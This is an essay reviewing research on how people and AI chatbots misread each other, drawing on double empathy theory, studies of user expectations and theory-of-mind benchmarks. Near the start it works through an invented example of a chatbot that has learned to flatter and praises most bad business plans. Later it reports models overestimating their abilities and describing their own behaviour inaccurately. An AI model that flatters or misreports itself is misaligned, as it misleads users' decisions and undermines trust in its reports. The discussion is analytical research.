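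A direct person can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If they give only a 10 per cent chance that a colleague is conventionally polite, they will put the probability of hostility at 16 per cent when it should be 70 per cent, and will miss a real insult. Both people can reason about minds, yet each misreads the other. This doesn't refute the deficit account, because accurately judging how a stranger communicates is itself a skill, and some people are presumably better at it.

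Maya has also overlooked that the reply is evidence of how Tom speaks. Suppose polite speakers say "That is wrong" about 5 per cent of the mistakes they notice, and direct speakers about 50 per cent. If Maya was 90 per cent sure that Tom was a polite speaker, his reply should lower that to 47 per cent, and her estimate of hostility to 0.38. A second blunt reply would lower the estimate of hostility to about 0.15. A misreading therefore lasts only if something stops people learning. For example, Maya might avoid Tom after the first reply and never hear the second.

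A chatbot that agrees with its user can lead to the same kind of error. Suppose a user describes a business plan that has an even chance of being sound, and the chatbot praises it. A candid adviser might praise 90 per cent of sound plans and 20 per cent of bad ones, so that praise would raise the chance that the plan is sound from 50 to 82 per cent. A chatbot that has learned to please might praise 95 per cent of sound plans and 80 per cent of bad ones, so its praise should raise the chance only to 54 per cent. A user who mistakes the chatbot for a candid adviser would be about 28 percentage points too confident, despite understanding every word. The chatbot's criticism would be much more informative than its praise, since it should lower the chance from 50 to 20 per cent.

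These figures are invented, and how readily real chatbots agree with people has to be measured. But this error would probably last longer than Maya's, because a flatterer and a candid adviser would both praise a sound plan, and the user may not find out for years which plans were bad.

A chatbot can also misunderstand its user. Someone who knows nothing about another person's mind assumes it is average. If most people who ask a chatbot to clean up a letter want it to sound more professional, a chatbot that treats a tenant as a typical user will remove the bluntness she wanted to keep in hers.

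### Misreadings that build over time

Maya's error concerns one remark, but Bolis, Dumas and Schilbach (2023), in *Interpersonal attunement in social interactions*, consider what such errors do over months and years. Their dialectical misattunement hypothesis treats autism and various psychiatric conditions as partly a mismatch that develops between people, not only a malfunction in one brain. Each person's expectations and habits of reacting come from earlier interactions. A non-autistic child who has only ever played with other non-autistic children may have what statisticians call narrow priors, meaning that she expects a small range of reactions and finds any others very surprising. She may draw back if an autistic child makes repetitive movements when stressed. Neither child then learns much about the other, and their next meeting is likely to go worse. Bolis and colleagues suggest that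 years of exclusion may affect the autistic child's development more than the initial difference did.

Bolis and colleagues regard double empathy as an important idea that leaves the underlying bodily and mental processes mostly unexplained, and they offer their hypothesis to fill that gap. It predicts that pairs of similar people will interact more smoothly "in certain scales", and that pairs who have adjusted to each other, similar or not, will do best. As support, they cite a finding that people with similar levels of autistic traits report better friendships, though friendship is closer to rapport than to understanding. *Reduced nonverbal interpersonal synchrony in autism spectrum disorder independent of partner diagnosis* provides evidence against the prediction about similar pairs, reporting that autistic people coordinated their movements with a partner less, whether or not the partner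 was autistic. The phrase "in certain scales" is also vague enough to make failed predictions easy to explain away.

Only part of this hypothesis carries over to AI. Two people drift apart because both of them change, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Over several months, only the user's expectations develop, and some of them suddenly become outdated when the company releases a new version. A spiral is easier to imagine within one conversation, because each reply depends on what came before. For example, the tenant's complaint produced a warm apology and an even more formal letter, which gave her more to complain about.

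Relevance theory, an account of how people interpret what others say, helps explain why neither side expects a misunderstanding. Listeners look for an interpretation that gives them a lot of information for little effort, and speakers leave out whatever they think the listener can work out. A fact is "manifest" to someone who can notice or infer it, and "mutually manifest" to two people if it is manifest to both and both can tell that it is. Autistic and non-autistic people follow the same principles of communication, but Williams, Wharton and Jagoe (2021) suggest in *Mutual (Mis)understanding* that different things stand out to each group, so either may wrongly assume that a fact is mutually manifest.

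Williams and colleagues' own study gave this idea less support than they expected. Eight autistic adults each had three conversations of about ten minutes about loneliness: one with someone they knew, one with a non-autistic stranger and one with an autistic stranger. The researchers searched 240 minutes of transcripts for breakdowns and found very few in any of the three kinds of conversation. In one of the clearer cases, an autistic man who said he didn't know what loneliness felt like argued with his non-autistic wife over whether an experience she described counted as loneliness. The researchers did find that conversations between two autistic people flowed better and had more rapport, though they knew which speakers were autistic when they judged this. People may be quite good at working around differences in what seems relevant, at least when talking face to face about a shared subject.

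A chatbot has less information than a friend would. A friend in the tenant's kitchen would have felt the cold and guessed that the blunt sentence was deliberate, but the chatbot had only her text and what it had learned in training about letters like hers. A friend who was puzzled would also have looked puzzled. The chatbot produced a fluent draft, and she could not tell from it which facts were missing.

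### How people and language models differ

In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) cite double empathy as an example of the general principle that people read similar minds more accurately. They suggest in passing that this principle presumably applies to some degree between humans and AI systems. Humans who differ in personality or culture still share a biology, a set of senses and a need for food and water. An AI system shares none of these, so humans and AI systems start with less in common.

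By the logic of Maya's example, these differences cause misreading only if they change what a remark or an action means. Running on computer chips makes language models very different from humans, but knowing this doesn't help the tenant understand what her chatbot means by "cleaned up".

Having a body changes what words signify. When a tired colleague offers to redraft a letter, the offer is evidence of goodwill because the colleague is giving up part of the evening. A chatbot gives up no free time when it makes the same offer, so people who infer the same goodwill from it are relying on a sacrifice the chatbot hasn't made.

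Learning history also matters, though less obviously, because it affects which abilities occur together. Children learn language from a fairly small number of people, while acting in the world and seeing how others respond. A language model learns from text and ratings instead, so its abilities may not come in the combinations that people expect. A person who can draft an elegant legal letter can almost certainly correct the spelling in a plain one and leave the rest alone, so the tenant's experience of people gave her good reason to expect the same of the chatbot. In terms of mind-space, she was relying on a correlation between abilities that holds for humans but may fail for a model. She could keep making this mistake even after a good deal of practice, because she would draw the wrong conclusion about the next ability from each one she had correctly observed.

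Humans and AI systems also differ in what they remember between conversations. A friend who forgot last week's quarrel would seem indifferent. A language model does not normally learn from individual conversations as they happen, so its forgetting a quarrel is not evidence of how much the quarrel mattered. Many products do save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, but the user may not know what the system has kept.

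The influences on a reply also differ. A person's reply reflects their aims, reputation and relationship with the listener, while a model's reflects what earned approval in training, company instructions that the user may never see, and usually some deliberate randomness in the choice of words. Two different answers to the same question would suggest that a person had changed their mind, but a chatbot's answers may differ only because of this randomness.

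These differences give good reason to think that humans and language models are dissimilar in ways that matter for understanding. They cause trouble because the chatbot's wording hides them. A strong foreign accent reminds listeners not to assume too much, but fluent, considerate English suggests a familiar kind of speaker. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that people perceive robots with human speech patterns as more human, and they advise developers not to make a system seem more like a person than it is. They also suggest that users develop a "theory of AI mind" by learning how a particular system reasons and acts instead of relying on what they know about people.

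### What models learn from human writing

Two differently built minds may not misunderstand each other equally. Nonzero's *ChatGPT is capable of cognitive empathy* quotes the psychologist Michal Kosinski's argument that human language is "replete with descriptions of mental states", so a model trained to produce it may learn to track them. Developers have trained language models on more quarrels, confessions and complaints than anyone could read in a lifetime. Most people have been familiar with chatbots for only a few years, and the chatbots keep changing. If a good mind-space depends on exposure, people should misread language models more than the models misread people.

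Double empathy between humans and language models would be lopsided, as it is in Milton's account. The language model would be in the position of the autistic minority, who have had to study the non-autistic majority, and its human users would be in the position of that majority, who never needed to study autistic people.

However, exposure to writing has limits. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that novels and online forums mostly describe social life from the outside, whereas a chatbot has to take part in it. They cite tests in which performance fell sharply when models had to keep track of individual perspectives through a dialogue. The models often included characters who had not heard the relevant information. Current models may well do better, but the distinction between describing social life and taking part in it still holds.

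Knowledge of people in general also differs from knowledge of the person typing. Conway and colleagues distinguish three sources of success or failure: how accurate someone's mind-space is, how well they can locate a particular person in it, and how much they tend to use that location. Human writing can do a lot to make a model's mind-space accurate, but the chatbot had only a few lines from which to locate the tenant. Whether a model uses that location depends on what training rewarded. It could have all the knowledge it needed to recognise deliberate bluntness and still smooth the letter, because raters usually prefer that.

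This weakens the case for attributing the chatbot's errors to a mismatch. If a model has learned a great deal about people and still misunderstands the tenant, the more likely causes are missing information and a badly chosen reward. The tenant can supply the information, and the company can change the reward, without making the model more like a human. The mismatch account is more convincing for the tenant's errors about the chatbot, since she was applying knowledge of one kind of mind to another.

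### Whether a chatbot has a point of view

The comparison so far assumes that there is something on the machine's side to misread. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that people cannot empathise with ChatGPT because it has no substantive point of view. She leaves open whether ChatGPT could understand people. She gives three arguments, each based on a different account of empathy.

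The argument from emotion holds that we can empathise only with someone or something that has emotions, which we either feel or take into account, and that we therefore cannot empathise with ChatGPT, which has none. Currie's reasons are that ChatGPT has no body or feelings, doesn't regard anything as good or bad for itself, and lacks a real grasp of emotional concepts. The missing body is a good reason to doubt that ChatGPT is ever sad in the way people are. The claim about concepts is weaker, because she infers it from the fact that ChatGPT produces words by statistical association. That describes the system's task but leaves open what internal structure it has developed to perform it.

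Fiction is a problem for the premise about what empathy requires. Currie accepts that people empathise with characters in novels, who have no actual emotions, because readers can imagine goals that fit the traits the author has given them. If consistent, imaginable traits are enough in a novel, it is hard to see why they aren't enough for the assistant character that a company has trained its model to present. A user's response to that character would then be empathy, even if it was misplaced.

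Currie's argument from values draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, for whom empathising means understanding what someone values in the way that they value it. Currie imagines Sarah, an activist who must choose between staying with her coastal community and leaving to study environmental law. Empathising with Sarah requires understanding what this community means to her and what she would lose by leaving, not just knowing that she values community and justice. Currie argues that ChatGPT values nothing in particular, so there is nothing of this kind to understand about it.

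This is plausible for a system with no lasting aims of its own. But Currie also writes that if ChatGPT could query the world on its own in pursuit of a goal, there would be something it is like for it to have subjective values. Many chatbots now search the web and take long series of actions towards a goal, usually one set by a user. It seems much more likely that her condition is too easy to meet than that these systems come close to having values they experience, since a program can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Her argument would be stronger without this concession.

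The argument from belief matters most here, because the tenant's trouble was cognitive. According to Currie, ChatGPT has no substantive beliefs, because it does not evaluate the sentences it produces as true or false. Cognitive empathy therefore fails as well, since there are no beliefs to share or understand. She compares ChatGPT to someone who knows that the words "chlorophyll" and "photosynthesis" often appear together but has no idea why leaves change colour. She also does not accept consistent answers as proof of belief. Following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, she holds that someone who really believes women are men's intellectual equals will not only say so but also treat women accordingly and not be surprised when a woman makes a clever remark.

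A functionalist would reject the premise that ChatGPT has no beliefs, or at least ask for better evidence. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief because of what causes it, how it combines with other states and what it leads to. On this view, if something inside a model changes with the evidence, supports further inferences and guides what the model does, it is a belief or something close to one, even if the model acquired it by learning to predict words. Schwitzgebel's standard suits the functionalist quite well, because it depends on what a system would do in many circumstances, which researchers can test. A coding assistant that finds a faulty file, avoids it for the rest of the task and later warns the user about it meets a small part of that standard.

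However, behaviour alone can't settle whether language models have beliefs. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague, either after thinking about what the colleague wants or out of habit. An onlooker can't tell which, but the difference matters to a functionalist because the two involve different internal processes. The question is therefore still open, and Currie is more confident that language models don't have beliefs than her evidence allows.

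Another response is to define empathy from the recipient's side. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* notes that people often feel cared for by AI systems, whereas older models of empathy centre on the empathiser's own embodied emotion, which AI lacks. It proposes studying the functions that empathy serves in relationships and giving more weight to people's lived experience. The field has no agreed definition of empathy, as Bollen's count of 31 conceptions showed, but a philosopher writing for Stuff (2024) insists on a stricter one, in which genuine empathy requires feeling what the other person's emotion is like.

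The proposal does not answer Currie, because it concerns the empathy that people receive from AI, while she writes about the empathy that AI might receive from people. If we apply the new definition to her case, we have to ask whether the chatbot feels understood, which is harder to answer than her original question.

Feeling understood is also a poor guide to whether one has been understood. The tenant could have found the apology comforting while the chatbot was making her letter worse. Such feelings depend partly on who people think they are talking to. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent experiments, reports that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate a text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it. A label may therefore change how comforting a message is without changing how well it fits the reader's situation.

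### What requires experience and what does not

Affective empathy means sharing another's feelings, so both sides must be able to feel. If a chatbot feels nothing, it cannot share a user's feelings and has none for the user to share. Whether people could owe accommodation to such a system is a separate moral question.

Mutual modelling requires only that each side form expectations about the other and act on them. The tenant has to predict what the chatbot will do with her request, and the chatbot needs internal states that track what she wants well enough to shape its reply. She can be wrong about whether it will leave her blunt sentence alone even if the chatbot has no conscious experience, just as a sailor can be wrong about a storm.

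Unlike a storm, which does not respond to the sailor, a chatbot replies according to what it has picked up about the user. Her next message depends on how she interprets that reply, so an error by either can lead to an error by the other. Extending double empathy to AI requires this feedback loop, and Currie's arguments, even if they are all sound, do not rule it out. They do make "empathy" a misleading word for it. If Currie is right, the chatbot had no point of view for the tenant to miss, but the tenant still predicted its behaviour badly and asked for the wrong thing.

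## How people misread AI systems

The tenant's chatbot wrote such good English that she expected it to fix the spelling and leave the rest alone. People make guesses like this whenever they choose what to use an AI system for, since they can't try every task first. Researchers have measured how people make these guesses and how often they are wrong, though many of the models in these studies are now several generations old.

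### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for the way people revise their expectations of how a model will do on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong.

In one survey, participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 tasks, which ranged from chemistry to tracking footballers as they swap positions. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so later rounds of the survey concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt one. The revisions were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict many of them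 from the text of the questions. By its estimates, people are more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer (46 per cent) than a right one (32 per cent).

A more capable model can therefore mislead people more. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Someone who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may well trust it with all three. Suppose she asks each model one question of every kind she trusts it with, gaining a point for each right answer and losing *k* points for each wrong one. She scores 1 with the first model, which she trusts only with arithmetic, and 2 − *k* with the second. If *k* is greater than 1, she does worse with the more capable model.

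To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers tested eight of them, using BERT's predictions in place of live participants. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, when mistakes and successes mattered equally, but the worst, 0.379, when mistakes counted 99 times as much. Much smaller models scored slightly higher in the second case, including Alpaca at 0.392.

That gap is small. Because the score weights mistakes so heavily, it nearly equals the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong. People would therefore have been about 62 per cent confident in GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong, and about 61 per cent confident in Alpaca on the questions Alpaca got wrong. The score barely reflects how many mistakes a model makes, and GPT-4 presumably made fewer. Its mistakes were no easier to foresee than a weak model's, but people relying on it would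 not necessarily have suffered more of them.

Newer models make mistakes less often, which may make people less watchful. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the best chatbots answered about 95 per cent of questions on emerging news correctly, and argues that this level of accuracy encourages reliance in a way that 70 per cent accuracy would not.

### Familiar and unfamiliar bundles of abilities

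Judging people by a few answers usually works because human abilities tend to come together. Hardly anyone learns multivariable calculus without learning single-variable calculus first. Exams can also test a whole concept with a few well-chosen questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such questions are valid tests of a model only if it misunderstands concepts as people do. It tested models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and found that even capable models often appeared to understand a concept but then went wrong in ways that people don't.

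Among people, success depends largely on how difficult a problem is, so someone who fails an easy problem will probably fail a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for people, but it was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on those. Difficulty affected their predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as their predictions for people (a slope of 0.32 instead of 0.65). They made some allowance for the difference between people and machines, but the correct slope was about zero.

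*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

In a follow-up, Vafa and colleagues compared judgments about models with judgments about people. Participants saw one answer to a chemistry or logic question and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. They knew that some answers came from people and others from AI systems, but not which were which, so prejudice against machines can't explain the results. Their confidence matched the human answers better than the models' answers, as it should if human abilities go together in the way people expect. However, the human answers came from only 15 people, so the study needs repeating on a larger scale.

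ChatGPT became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry" when it could already pass a business-school exam. That error is old, but models' abilities are still uneven. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared three models, including GPT-5.2, with 267 first-year physics students on 21 questions about relativity in classical mechanics. On five of the questions, the models' answers differed sharply from the students' answers and from one another's. A teacher who had marked the other sixteen answers could probably guess fairly well how a student would do on those five, but should be much less sure about a model.

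Knowing which subjects a model is good at may not help much either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied widely even between tasks based on the same dataset. This may be partly due to how models generalise. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) concludes that the generalisations that come naturally to people and to models differ in kind as well as degree. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that unevenness matters less if users can find the weak spots. If they can't, even a model that is very good on average can be hard to use well.

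How a system is presented can make this harder. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 117 people to assign a long series of mathematics problems to either a human or an AI. On one set of problems, humans were right 78 per cent of the time and the AI 66 per cent. On the other, humans were right 23 per cent of the time and the AI again 66 per cent, so the best policy was to use the AI for the second set only. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it both sets. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15 per cent did. This supports van der Meulen and colleagues' advice not to make a system seem more human than it is.

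People also reject useful systems because their mistakes look strange. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot most of whose answers are very useful. Some of the mistakes were easier to understand than others. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat would be no help, but a person might have misheard the question that way. An answer about baby food would be equally useless, and from a person it would suggest that they weren't listening at all. Of the parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39 per cent chose to receive a link to Dewey afterwards, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more understandable kind.

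### Expecting a chatbot to choose as people do

Many tasks have no correct answer, so users must predict what a system will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 people made economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet or give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, their predictions were on average closer to what people had chosen than to what the chatbot, GPT-4o, chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto the chatbot. Those who gave away more tended to expect it to give more.

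According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as models of others, which predicts this kind of error. He and colleagues also asked another 300 people to predict what other humans would choose. These participants projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their predictions were much more accurate. Projection appears to cause less error when the other party really is similar. Bonezzi (2022) argues that people's sense of understanding human decisions better than algorithmic ones is partly an illusion, because both are opaque. He and colleagues' comparison does not depend on that sense, though, because they measured accuracy.

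People who had used AI more did not predict GPT-4o's choices any better. This is some evidence against the mind-space theory's suggestion that people will learn to read language models with practice. But using a chatbot to draft emails doesn't show someone how it would divide money with a stranger. A fairer test would show people a series of the model's choices and see whether their predictions improved.

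He and colleagues also work out who loses most from projection. Suppose the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from what the person wants, and a chatbot always chooses what suits the average user. Ana's taste is 15 units from the average, so she loses 225 points if the chatbot chooses for her. She would lose only 100 by choosing for herself, without studying the problem. But if she assumes that the gap between her taste and the chatbot's choice is half its real size, she expects to lose only about 56 points by letting it choose. She therefore lets it choose, and loses 125 points more than she needed to. Ben's taste is 25 units from the average. Under the same assumption, he expects to lose about 156 points if the chatbot chooses, so he chooses for himself and loses 100. Ben does better than Ana because his taste is unusual enough that, even when he underestimates the gap, he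 still expects to do better by choosing for himself.

The problem in the calculus example can also arise with tastes rather than abilities. A chatbot that comes closer to what people want can leave them worse off if the improvement leads them to delegate when they still shouldn't.

Even the time saved by delegating to AI is hard to predict. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI help to save more than a minute on a task, and misjudged the saving on all four kinds of task, easy or hard.

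### Reading too much in

People can misjudge both what a model is and what it can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors: treating models as agents with beliefs and rights, and dismissing their abilities as mere parroting.

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human, is much older than language models. In the 1960s, users credited a simple pattern-matching program called ELIZA with understanding and empathy. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes anthropomorphism as an automatic response that occurs even in experts.

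The tenant made this error about feeling when she took the apology as a sign of concern. People can make a similar mistake about memory. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, includes a quiz in which one wrong answer is that examples typed into a chat permanently change the model for all future users. Someone who believed this might correct a chatbot on Monday and assume the correction still applied in a new chat on Tuesday.

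People can also misread an AI system's offer to help. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found two in which a model claimed it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to. When a human tutor offers to help, she has probably taught the subject before, and she risks her reputation if she can't. A chatbot's offer provides neither assurance, because the chatbot has no career to damage and may have learned the phrase as part of a helpful-sounding reply.

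Asking a model about itself is not a reliable way to correct these misreadings. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), all the models tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks they would solve, although most were better than chance at predicting which ones. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with measurements of it and found an average correlation of only 0.04. Predictions based only on other models' behaviour reached 0.53. A person who says "I tend to give in when people push back" has usually noticed themselves doing it, but a similar remark from a model may only reflect what people write about chatbots.

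Still, treating a model as having beliefs is not always a mistake. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from their answers to questions about probability, then used those beliefs to predict their decisions. The predictions remained highly accurate in unfamiliar domains for the most capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones. These results suggest that a capable model's estimates about the world predict its decisions better than its descriptions of itself predict its behaviour, though they don't prove that models have beliefs in Currie's sense.

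People can also treat a chatbot like a person without believing that it is one. For *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which 22 qualitative researchers used chatbots to analyse interview transcripts. The team compared what participants said about AI with their chat logs. One participant praised Claude with "Excellent work!" but afterwards described AI as a car they were driving. Another asked the chatbot "What if I took a constructivist approach?", as one might ask a colleague, and later compared writing prompts to riding a bike. Gulay and colleagues call this gap between how people describe an AI system and how they interact with it "relational dissonance".

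Relational dissonance, in which people call a chatbot a tool but don't treat it like one, shouldn't be regarded as an error. People swear at printers without thinking that printers can hear them. They may praise a chatbot out of habit, or to steer its next answer, for example by telling it that its previous summary was better. Relational dissonance is therefore weak evidence that people hold false beliefs about chatbots. But it does give researchers a reason to look at chat logs as well as questionnaires, because how people describe a chatbot may not match how they treat it.

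### Reading too little in

The opposite error is to take a model's failure on a test designed for humans as proof that it lacks an ability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call the general tendency to judge models by human standards without good reason anthropocentric bias. They start from the distinction between competence, the knowledge underlying an ability, and performance, the observable behaviour (Firestone, 2020). Students can perform well without competence if they cheat, or badly despite competence if they panic.

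Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that models have knowledge. They complain that researchers often use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away a model's successes but seldom to excuse its failures. One form of this bias, "auxiliary oversight", is to ignore the possibility that something other than a lack of the tested ability caused a failure. Gernsbacher and Yergeau made a similar complaint about the puppet test for theory of mind, which a child can fail because of a limited vocabulary.

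In one case, language models' apparent disadvantage disappeared when the test changed. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences such as "The keys that the man by the cabinets holds are rusty." But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

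Another case, still in dispute, concerns whether models can reason by analogy. Models have matched people on puzzles such as working out that if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did much worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without software tools. Researchers could settle this by giving the model a counting tool and checking whether it still fails.

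*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a coding assistant, had trouble with a chess endgame even though it could use tools and feedback repeatedly while it worked. The paper suggests that it lacked metacognition, the ability to monitor and adjust one's own thinking, but concedes that a later version may succeed. Failure with such help is better evidence of a missing ability than failure without it, but it isn't proof, because an obstacle that nobody has thought of may remain.

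The possibility that a model failed because the test was bad could be used to excuse any failure. If researchers took every success as evidence of competence but always blamed the test for failures, no result could count against a model. Similarly, if they always blamed masking when autistic people misunderstood each other, no such misunderstanding could count against double empathy. Anyone who blames the test should therefore identify the obstacle, remove it and show that the failure goes away.

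Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. A model that had memorised a table of sums would not be competent at addition, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no human adds that way. This is compatible with the findings about Potemkin understanding, since a non-human method can be sound and still be a reason to test more widely before assuming that success on a few questions will carry over to others.

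Performance matters more to the tenant than competence, because an ability the chatbot doesn't use on her letter doesn't help her. But knowing the difference can keep her from giving up too early. The chatbot may be able to leave her blunt sentence alone even though it didn't, and a clearer request would help her find out.

### Seeing people as language models

*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) describes the reverse error, the biased belief that human minds work like large language models. People may infer this because models can talk like them. Capraro suggests that AI vocabulary also encourages the belief, as people start to call their own thoughts "pattern completion" or their false memories "hallucinations". He argues that similar language does not show similar thinking, since humans use language as creatures with bodies, needs and responsibilities.

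Some such comparisons are harmless. Boing Boing's *The case for thinking of yourself as a meat-based language model* (2026) describes an essay by Arturo Nereu, who has read more than 300 books in five years and remembers almost none of them in detail. Nereu sees parallels between this and how language models absorb text, but doesn't quite conclude that people are language models. Capraro accepts comparisons like this and objects only when someone turns a partial similarity into a general theory of the mind.

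Barenholtz defends a much stronger comparison on his blog. He argues that people, like language models, take in large amounts of language word by word and learn its statistics, and that models show how predicting the next word can be enough to take account of what comes later. Capraro defines this general view as a bias from the start, which is too quick, because how far human language depends on prediction is an empirical question. His objection is still a good one against anyone whose only evidence is that people and models produce similar sentences.

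Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. If it spreads, it could lead people to misread one another. One of his examples is a doctor who pays too much attention to what patients say and too little to how they look, and so underestimates how ill a fluent patient is.

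## How AI systems misread people

The tenant's chatbot misread her too. It may have been unable to work out what she wanted, or it may have been able to tell her if asked but failed to use that knowledge when it rewrote the letter. Tests of theory of mind in language models suggest that the second kind of failure happens quite often.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

Researchers have given language models many written versions of the Sally-Anne puppet test. *Heartificial Intelligence* cites a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues as evidence that the models have advanced theory of mind. But success on a classic test is hard to interpret, because a model's training data probably includes many descriptions of it, with the right answer.

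*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used new stories instead. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story leaves out words like "sees" and "thinks", which might hint at what the question is about. The model then answers three questions: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Language models drafted 3,600 such stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all accepted.

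They have since added newer models to the results. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers, where guessing would earn 50:

| Model | Does the person know? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
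| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All six models nearly always recognised that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but several then judged her as if she did. GPT-4o scored 15 per cent, much worse than guessing, so it was repeatedly making the same mistake, which is also the one children make when they fail the puppet test. The models made it mainly when the question no longer mentioned what the person knew.

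In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, but the neighbour would more likely offer to help her carry it. Asking the model to think step by step didn't help. Its reasoning covered the danger of snake bites at some length but never mentioned that the neighbour couldn't see inside the box.

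The question about reasonableness is a little ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea even for someone who can't know about the mould. This may explain some of the lowest scores. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do, and the question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model tested, so current models may do much better. But scores did not improve steadily with newer models. On both of the harder questions, o1-preview easily beat the later o1, and GPT-5 did worse than either o1-preview or DeepSeek-R1. Newer models that do better on other tests could still have this weakness, so each one would have to be tested.

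In one experiment, researchers put a model's own answer about what the person knew back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score then rose from 67 to 97 per cent for predicting behaviour and from 25 to 84 per cent for judging it. Claude could evidently make the inference but did not make it unprompted. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, and Llama 3.1 405B less again. They still judged only 42 and 26 per cent of cases correctly, respectively, so both had trouble using the information even when it was in the prompt.

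In terms of the mind-space theory, these models can locate a person but often don't use the location. This looks more like a weak ability than a mismatch, because Mary isn't alien to a system that has just correctly stated what she knows. It also suggests that the tenant could ask the chatbot to list what she seems to want to keep before asking it to edit the letter.

### What the empathy tests measured

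In *Heartificial Intelligence*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all outscored people on the test about misunderstandings and white lies, with perfect marks. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the human scores came from earlier studies of schoolchildren, and the best-scoring group was eight years old.

A multiple-choice test about which emotion a situation would cause used a tougher comparison group, psychology students. GPT-4o scored 80 per cent and the students 71, while Claude and Gemini did about as well as the students. The relevant facts are in the text, as they are in the question of whether Mary knows about the mould, and a model doesn't have to notice for itself that someone's feelings matter to the task.

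The models tested on photographs of people's eyes recognised some emotions far better than others. Gemini recognised anger 81 per cent of the time but happiness only 6 per cent, while a group of master's students scored between 63 and 70 per cent on every emotion. Such unevenness makes models hard for people to predict, and it can also lead models to misread people.

The test of affective empathy was a questionnaire about the respondent's own emotional reactions to others. Psychology students averaged about 44.5 points, GPT-4o scored 14, and five of the eleven models scored zero. A score of zero seems to reflect a refusal to claim any feelings more than it reflects coldness. Developers can train a model to deny having feelings or to speak warmly of them, and either would change its score without necessarily changing anything else about it.

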